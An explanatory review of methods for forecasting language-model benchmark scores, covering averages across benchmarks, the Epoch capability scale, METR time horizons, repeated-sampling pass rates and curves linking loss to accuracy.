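A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Unit tests can show this for a program, but a person who asks for medical advice and gets 1,024 different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

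## Are averages over many benchmarks easier to predict than single tasks?

Averages over many benchmarks are usually easier to predict than single tasks. Gadre and colleagues forecast a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within 3%, while their forecasts for single tasks missed by up to 82%. Averaging helps because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Even when the forecast of the average is accurate, the forecast for any one task may be badly wrong.

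### Forecasting 17 tasks at once

Gadre and colleagues worked in two steps. They first predicted a model's loss from its training compute C and from M, the number of training tokens per parameter:

loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a, b and η are fitted numbers. The researchers then converted the predicted loss into an average error rate with the same exponential formula that Lourie and colleagues later applied to single tasks. The first step used five small training runs, with models of 11 million to 411 million parameters, and the second step added a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Together, the six runs used less than a twentieth of the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

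They did this for three training datasets: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, another collection of filtered web pages. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the true error rate. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The other three single tasks are multiple-choice.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
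|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

These are not percentage points. If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 80% is 24 points.

The two smallest figures in the last column must be partly luck. If the true average error rate is 50%, a prediction that is off by 0.05% is off by only 0.025 percentage points. Retraining the same model with another random seed would probably change the average by more than that. If each task's score varies by 1 point between seeds, independently of the others, the average of 17 tasks varies by about 0.24 points.

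The forecast also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second step, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. That model accounted for about nine-tenths of the compute used in the fit, so forecasting the average took far more compute than forecasting the loss, which they could do without that model.

A developer choosing between designs may care more about the order of the models than their exact scores. Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by predicted and by actual average error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

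### How much can averaging help?

Suppose a forecaster's errors on single tasks have a typical size of s, and the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of an average over K tasks is then

error of the average = s × sqrt(ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

The variance of the sum of K errors consists of K terms of s², one for each task, and K(K − 1) terms of ρs², one for each ordered pair of different tasks. Dividing by K² and taking the square root gives the formula.

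If s is 10 percentage points, the results are:

| Number of tasks | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

If the prediction errors on 25 tasks are independent, the error for their average is one-fifth of the error for a single task. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is about half, and going from 25 tasks to 100 hardly reduces it further. However many tasks the forecaster adds, the error can't fall below s × sqrt(ρ), where s is the typical error for a single task and ρ is the correlation between errors. At ρ = 0.2, averaging any number of tasks can't reduce the error more than averaging five independent ones would.

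Errors are correlated whenever something affects many tasks at once. If the forecast of the loss is too low, every score calculated from it will be too high. A new post-training method, or more exam-style questions in the training text, can shift scores on a group of benchmarks in the same direction. Some tasks are also nearly identical, like the two versions of HellaSwag among the 17.

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average more accurately than this formula suggests. On C4, their four single-task predictions typically missed by about 44%. Averaging 17 independent misses of that size would leave a miss of about 11%, but the actual miss was 0.14%. The comparison is rough, because each percentage refers to a different error rate and the four tasks may not be typical (OpenBookQA isn't one of the 17). Still, part of the difference probably comes from the shape of the curves.

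Suppose scores on 20 tasks jump from 25% to 75%, each at a different amount of compute. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part of a task's curve can't tell when the jump will come. The average rises by only 2.5 points at each jump, so its curve is close to a smooth slope, and a simple formula can fit it well even though it would fit none of the individual tasks. This works only if the jumps are spread out. If all 20 tasks require an answer letter and the model learns to answer by letter at one particular scale, the average jumps too.

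### The tasks that an average leaves out of sight

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks because small models already beat chance clearly on them. The average was predictable even without this selection. When they included all 46 tasks, their prediction was still off by less than 3%. As they made the selection stricter, down to about six tasks, the error stayed below 10%.

That result is striking because Lourie and colleagues judged only 18 of the 46 tasks to be predictable individually. But the other tasks are easy to forecast while models are still guessing, because a forecast that scores will stay at chance is correct until models start to improve. Until then, these tasks add almost nothing to the error of the average, but they also add nothing to its rise, so the forecaster gets no warning of later improvement. If ten of the 46 tasks later improved by 40 points each, the average would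 rise 8.7 points more than the curve predicted.

A single ability can change even more without much effect on the average. Suppose a developer forecasts a model's scores on 20 tasks, one of which is breaking into a computer network. The forecasts are exactly right on the other 19, but on the network task the developer predicts 5% and the model scores 65%. The forecast of the average is off by only 3 points. Most people would call that a good forecast, but the developer was wrong about the one result that should have affected its safety precautions. A similar error on a task with great commercial value could also go unnoticed.

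Opposite trends on different tasks can also cancel out in the average, as they did between MMLU's easy and hard questions. A forecast of no change in the average then looks perfect even though scores on the individual tasks changed.

An average also levels off as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks. Once a model scores 95% on six benchmarks out of ten, those six can raise the average by only 3 more points, however much better the next model is. An extrapolation of the average's earlier rise will therefore be too high. Replacing the old benchmarks with harder ones solves that problem, but the new average isn't comparable with the old one.

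### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around the ceiling by estimating how difficult each benchmark is. Their formula has the same form as the one that Truong and colleagues use for single questions. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is a slope and σ is again the S-shaped function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues, mostly at the research group Epoch AI, fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

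The scale has no natural zero, so WinoGrande's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula gives for WinoGrande and two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| Invented, medium | 2 | 4 | 17% | 59% | 93% |
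| Invented, hard | 4 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The same increase in capability from GPT-4 to GPT-5 adds 10 points on the first benchmark, 76 on the second and less than half a point on the third. The slope of a plain average would therefore depend mostly on how many medium benchmarks it included.

On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending the line gives a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028. The uncertainty is much wider when Ho and colleagues convert this forecast into the length of task that a model can complete. They estimate 17 weeks of human work, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

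They also tested the method using only data up to September 2024. Its forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because developers then began to release models trained to reason at length. Something similar happened in late 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of the same scale with different units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The aggregate is therefore regular enough to extrapolate for a year with a modest error. But a change in how developers train models moves all the benchmarks together, and averaging can't remove the resulting error.

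These forecasts are by date, so they depend on how fast developers increase compute and improve their methods, as well as on how compute affects performance. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed between generations. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Applying the older slope to the newer family would overestimate the gain from scale by about two-thirds.

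Very hard benchmarks remain a problem even on a common scale. Few models do well on them, so nearly all the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. They compare this with a finding in Owen's 2024 paper *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* that forecasts are especially hard before a score reaches the steep part of the curve.

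A single capability number also isn't enough to describe a model. On benchmarks where more than 40 models had a score, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Someone predicting these scores from the capability number alone would make the same errors for every new Claude model.

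### Forecasting the length of tasks

The best-known aggregate measures models in units of human time. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half of the time. The curve behind it is

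log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted. The horizon is the t at which p equals 0.5. If β is 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 77% on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

Time horizons describe average success on tasks of a given length, and results on single tasks differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was expected to succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A prediction of about 50% was therefore right for the group but poor for about two-thirds of the tasks in it.

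Horizons have grown exponentially, at a rate that is fairly insensitive to the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of a forecast by a little under five months. That is a small shift, but a factor of 2.3 would matter a lot to someone who wanted to know whether today's models can do a day's work.

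Even when time horizons double at a constant rate, some doublings can require more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks, allowing the relationship between task length and difficulty to be curved. They found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that later, harder doublings will arrive as quickly as the early ones.

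The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025 has so far predicted time horizons fairly closely. Converted with their own formula, it multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, that gives about 29 hours for November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The agreement is partly luck, given the uncertainty in the horizons, and METR had changed the tasks in between.

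METR had to change its task set because there were few tasks left that models failed. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older set. The new set has much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, where progress looks different. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon trend describes tasks whose answers a program can check, so it would be risky to apply it to tasks that depend on judgment.

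Ho and colleagues tested how well their aggregate capability numbers predict another aggregate, METR's horizons. They fitted a line from the capability numbers to the logarithm of the horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. With single benchmarks instead, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than no prediction, even though METR's tasks are largely software tasks. A few benchmarks did better than the aggregate, but on about half as many models or fewer. This is some of the best evidence for averaging, because the horizons were not part of the data behind the capability numbers.

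### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Even when two sets of tests agree with each other, they may not agree with how models perform on ordinary work. Epoch AI has started giving models jobs that its own staff do and grading the results by the standard it expects of employees. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

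A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on the two companies' newer models. They had the top two scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and were roughly tied. On the real tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither model met the employee standard on any task.

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model gained several points on the index but did not improve on work tasks, while Anthropic's improved on both. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have been enough to predict how both models did on work tasks.

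With so few tasks, part of the gap could be chance. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points across the 11 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 6 points, and a gap of 17 is almost certainly real. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 and the evidence for a real gap is much weaker. The tasks also come from a single employer, so a law firm or a hospital might see a different gap or none.

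Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can fail to reflect how well a model does useful work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Both would raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so they are shared errors in the formula for averages, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind to the index would not average them out.

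The choice of tasks can also decide which model comes first, so a company that picks a programming model from an overall ranking can choose badly. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the Epoch index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, because of its mathematics results, but trailed on software engineering, by 164 to 167. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on an aggregate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which covers 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering.

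Forecasts of progress have the same weakness. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities, the three measures that showed one were mostly about programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. An index with many such benchmarks will rise faster when their scores do, and a forecaster who applies its trend to other kinds of work may predict gains that don't come.

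## Can better measurement restore predictability?

Two small models that both score zero on a task may not be equally far from solving it. One might succeed once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a million. An average over benchmarks can't show this difference, because both models score zero on this task, but a finer measurement of the task can. Such measurements reveal trends where ordinary scores are flat, and they already help developers choose between training texts. Researchers have also used them to forecast task performance. These forecasts reach about 2 to 100 times the compute of the largest model used to fit them, compared with a thousand times for OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval results.

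### Ranking training texts with small models

A developer choosing between training datasets needs to predict only which one will produce the better large model, which is easier than predicting that model's score. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models can be used to make this prediction. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

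Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these models took only about 2% of the compute of a large one, because the amount of text grew in proportion to model size and compute therefore grew with the square of model size.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit curves to results from several model sizes and pick the training text with the highest predicted score. None chose better than ranking the texts at a single model size with the same compute. Curve fitting should be able to detect when a text that starts behind will overtake another at larger sizes, which a ranking at one size misses. The curves often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. Even at the largest size, the standard deviation between random seeds could reach 2 percentage points.

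Ranking is easier than predicting a score because errors that affect both candidates equally cancel out. Suppose a forecaster predicts 40% for one text and 44% for another, and the large models score 50% and 53%. Both predictions are about ten points too low, but the forecaster still picks the better text. Noise in the small models' scores can still reverse the order. If their true scores differ by 2 points and each measured score has an independent error of 1 point, they come out in the right order 92% of the time. If they differ by half a point, this falls to 64%. Many of the wrong choices are therefore probably between texts that are almost equally good, where picking the worse one makes little difference.

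Crude measures often worked best for small models. On five of the ten benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct answer and the summed probability of all the options were both better than accuracy for choosing between training texts at small scale. Choice-normalised probability takes the wrong options into account, as accuracy does, but on these benchmarks it was no better than accuracy until the models were close to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the summed probability shows whether a model was trained on much text about the subject. This would explain why it helps to compare training texts, even though it can't show whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, accuracy tended to overtake both crude measures.

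With continuous measures, results from models of about 10 million parameters, trained with 0.01% of the target compute, could be used to make over 80% of the choices correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. On BoolQ, only checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter target runs gave better results than guessing. On GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, small models gave results close to guessing with every measure. The target models were small, so these results don't show that the same choices would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

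Performance on reasoning tasks is harder to predict because small models rarely solve them. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a small model assigns to a solution written by a much stronger one, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the task. They report that this method ranks training texts with less than a hundredth of the compute used by the best earlier method.

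Patel and colleagues also use written solutions, but they need only the text, not the stronger model's probabilities. Their best measure for this purpose is how often the next token of the solution is among the small model's five most probable tokens, with more weight on common tokens. With models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, this measure ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, while ordinary benchmark accuracy needed over a tenth of the target compute to do as well. But it was the best of 80 candidates on these same 25 texts, so it may do less well on new ones.

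A measure that ranks training texts well can still rank finished models poorly. On the 18 models that Patel and colleagues compared, the measure from Koh and colleagues had an average correlation of only 0.33 with benchmark rankings, no better than loss on general text. No single measure worked well on all six benchmarks, but a weighted combination of the 80 measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose the weights.

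### Counting very rare successes

For tasks with written answers, one way to forecast scores, rather than just rankings, is to have small models try so many times that even very rare successes show up.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. The chance of seeing at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%, so an evaluator will almost always record zero. A model that is five times better will also score zero about 95% of the time. In 100,000 attempts, the first model should succeed about 10 times and the second about 50 times. Those counts typically vary by only about 3 and 7 due to chance, so the evaluator can tell the models apart.

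Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned this into a method called PassUntil. The evaluator draws answers one at a time, checks each one, and stops after r successes or at a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If the last success comes on attempt K, then

estimated pass rate = r / K

Easy questions need few attempts, so most of the computation goes to hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2, which makes the estimates rough. With r = 1, a lucky first attempt gives an estimate of 100%. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate with r = 1 and about twice the true rate with r = 2. The bias is smaller at higher pass rates, so it can make small models look better than they are and the curve look flatter than it is. A fixed 100,000 attempts per question would avoid this bias but take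 much more computation.

To forecast the pass rate of a model with N parameters, they fit

pass rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are fitted numbers. They trained two series of models on different texts, fitted the formula to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this once with a single curve for each benchmark and once with a separate curve for each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the reference answer. Date Understanding and Emoji Movie are BIG-Bench tasks. The errors in the table are percentages of the actual pass rate.

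| Task | Actual pass rate | Error, one curve per benchmark | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues highlight is the smallest of the four and must be partly luck, because it amounts to 0.003 percentage points, far less than HumanEval scores usually vary between random seeds. The extrapolation was also very short. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. These results are good evidence that small models improve steadily while their ordinary scores are near zero, but they don't show that the trend can be extrapolated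 very far.

PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. And some written tasks don't follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On five, pass rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

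Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have more than one way to solve a task. A method that improves slowly with size could produce most of the successes in small models, until one that improves faster overtakes it. A formula that includes two such methods fitted the five curves better, but it has more adjustable numbers, and they did not use it to predict a larger model's performance.

### Longer forecasts of pass rates

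Schaeffer and colleagues tried a longer extrapolation in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Their test had four steps:

1. Set a limit on training compute.
2. Fit the formula for pass@k to all checkpoints below the limit.
3. Predict the score of the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training.
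4. Raise the limit and repeat.

On GSM8K, forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts needed checkpoints with about a thirtieth of that compute. Adding models larger than this barely improved the forecasts. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted parameters were unstable.

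For 1 and 100 attempts, the remaining error was about 10% of −log(pass@k), not of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of that size means a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. The errors for 10,000 attempts were larger but are less serious than they look, because a forecast of 96% counts as an error of about 100% when the true rate is 98%.

The formula also includes a limit that performance approaches as compute grows. For a single attempt at GSM8K, the fitted limit is a pass rate of about 14%. Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, which gives a limit of about 2%. The two formulas predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's performance about equally well, so we can't tell from this test which limit is right, and it isn't safe to extrapolate much further with either formula. With 100 attempts or more, the first formula's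 limit rises to nearly 100%.

A third formula predicts the pass rate from the probability that the model gives to reference solutions. On GSM8K, its parameters hardly changed even when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it using only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On MATH, one parameter was stable over only a hundredfold range of compute. This stability did not make the forecasts more accurate overall. To use the formula before training a large model, a developer would also have to predict the probability that the model will give to the reference solutions.

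This pattern may not be limited to Pythia. Krajewski and colleagues found that on HumanEval, −log(pass@k) falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k, and falls more steeply for models trained with more compute.

Measuring pass rates this way takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the standard estimate of pass@k requires at least k answers to every problem. For k = 10,000 and 128 problems, that is 1.28 million answers per checkpoint. This is feasible when small models give short mathematics answers, but hardly feasible when an AI agent works on a task for hours.

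### Fine-tuning to bring a jump forward

Fine-tuning can help where repeated attempts don't, including on multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on similar questions moved the jump in MMLU scores to models with much less compute. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, use this effect to predict when models will start to succeed without fine-tuning. Their formulas are

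score = B + A × max(0, E(D) − L)

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise. The other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, and then extrapolate E(D) to a D as small as the handful of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

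Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.1 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers the starting point by 0.1, so a prompt with ten examples should start to work at a loss of 1.9. A small model with a loss of 1.95 would be enough to make this forecast, although it still scores at chance when prompted.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the predictions with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, their prediction of the loss at which models start to beat chance was accurate to within 0.1. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the first models to beat chance took 4.3 times as much compute as the last checkpoint that the forecast needed. The ratio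 was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise when the loss was 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss changes the predicted model size by nearly a factor of three. Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast because they had no larger Llama 2 model.

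The method predicts when scores will start to rise, which can be useful as a warning, but it isn't designed to predict how high they will go. Its lead is two to four times the compute, far shorter than that of OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts, which covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

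### From the substitute back to the score

A common objection to smooth substitute measures is that forecasters still have to convert them into the score people care about. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to loss. A loss of 1.0 on a task's reference answers doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy, so a forecaster has to measure real successes in some models to learn how loss and accuracy are related. That relationship may change in larger models.

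Patel and colleagues tested such a conversion on OLMo-3-7B. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted a curve relating one of their measures to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps. They then used the curve to predict accuracy at the final checkpoint (1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training). They did the same with general loss and with training compute. The table gives the prediction errors in percentage points.

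| Benchmark | Measure from written solutions | General loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measures more than halved the average error, but they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. All the results come from one training run, so they don't show whether the same curves would hold for a larger model. To make the forecast before the run ends, a developer would also have to predict the measure itself. In a separate test on harder benchmarks, Patel and colleagues predicted the measure over a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of about 3% of its range.

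The mathematics results in DataDecide show that a substitute measure can be predictable without predicting success. Results from small models could be used to choose between training texts with over 80% accuracy when the aim was to raise the large model's probability for the correct answer, but accuracy was close to chance when the aim was to have it solve more problems. DataDecide leaves open whether changing the aim would be justified. The change would be hard to justify for a developer whose users need problems solved.

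But some decisions don't require converting loss into task performance. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that a developer who keeps the training text fixed can choose between model designs by loss alone. If models with the same loss have the same abilities, the design that reaches each loss with less compute is better, whatever those abilities are.

The paper tests this on the question of whether a network should rescale its internal values before or after each processing step. In models with up to 134 million parameters, rescaling before each step reached a lower loss for the same compute, which agrees with the choice developers eventually made. Extending the loss curves to much larger models gave no clear answer. Rescaling after each step was predicted to eventually reach a lower loss if each curve could have its own lowest possible loss, but not if both had to share one. So a developer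 who compares designs by loss, without converting it into a task score, can still be unsure which is better at large scale.

When the training text changes, loss alone is no longer enough to predict task performance. Developers then need measures tied to the tasks, like those *Olmo 3* used for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

People who plan for risks usually can't avoid converting such measurements into a success rate. A company deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards against cyberattacks has to know how often the model will succeed at them, and it can't learn that from a ranking of training texts. It could measure the probability that its current models assign to a written solution, but if none of them has ever carried out such an attack, it has no successes to use in estimating how that probability relates to a success rate.

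## Can better curves restore predictability?

A forecaster who needs the benchmark score itself can look for a better curve to fit to it. Researchers have proposed several since 2022, and the best forecasts of larger models' scores are off by about two percentage points on average. These forecasts work only when at least some of the models used to fit the curve can already partly do the task, because no formula can locate a jump that those models show no sign of.

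### Two steps, through the loss on the answers

The most common method has the same two steps as the forecasts by Gadre and colleagues, but the first curve predicts loss on a task's correct answers instead of on general text. The second curve, usually S-shaped, converts that loss into accuracy.

In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta used this method to forecast the largest model's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the first curve was fitted to models trained with up to 10^22 operations and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as many. But Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the second curve, which converts loss to accuracy, and the largest of those used about 8 × 10^23 operations. The second curve therefore had to hold over a further 45-fold increase in compute, rather than 3,800-fold. The forecast also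 covers only one benchmark, so it can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method on more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of small models and used it to predict the scores of two larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute of the two targets. By the 6ND estimate, the 7-billion-parameter model used at least 30 times as much compute as any model in the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model at least 70 times as much. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Errors were larger on other tasks, where scores also tended to vary more between checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues left out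 BoolQ and WinoGrande.

A variant in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2025) predicts a separate loss for each kind of training text, such as code, and uses a small neural network to convert the losses into scores. Its forecasts for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters were within 10% of the actual scores on most benchmarks.

The choice of loss for the middle step may matter. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that models with the same training loss could score differently. On one exam benchmark, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at equal loss. On GSM8K, models trained with a falling learning rate did worse at equal loss than models trained with a constant one. These results conflict with the evidence cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* that equal loss means equal abilities, and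 are a reason to use loss on the task's own answers.

### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the middle step. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, A and α are fitted numbers, and Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tasks they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Hu and colleagues used the same shape for PassUntil, with model size in place of compute.

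Suppose a model has a Q of 2%, and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. Over five such increases, Q rises to 14%, 38%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The gains start small, grow, and then shrink, so two fitted numbers are enough to produce an S-shape.

The law holds under fairly narrow conditions. Every model in the main series was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, drawn from the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 instead, scores rose more than ten points above chance on only eight of the twelve benchmarks, and stayed near chance on code and mathematics. They also give a version for models trained on different numbers of tokens per parameter, which replaces the right-hand side with one term for parameters and one for tokens. Its predictions for held-out runs were off by 1.8 points on average.

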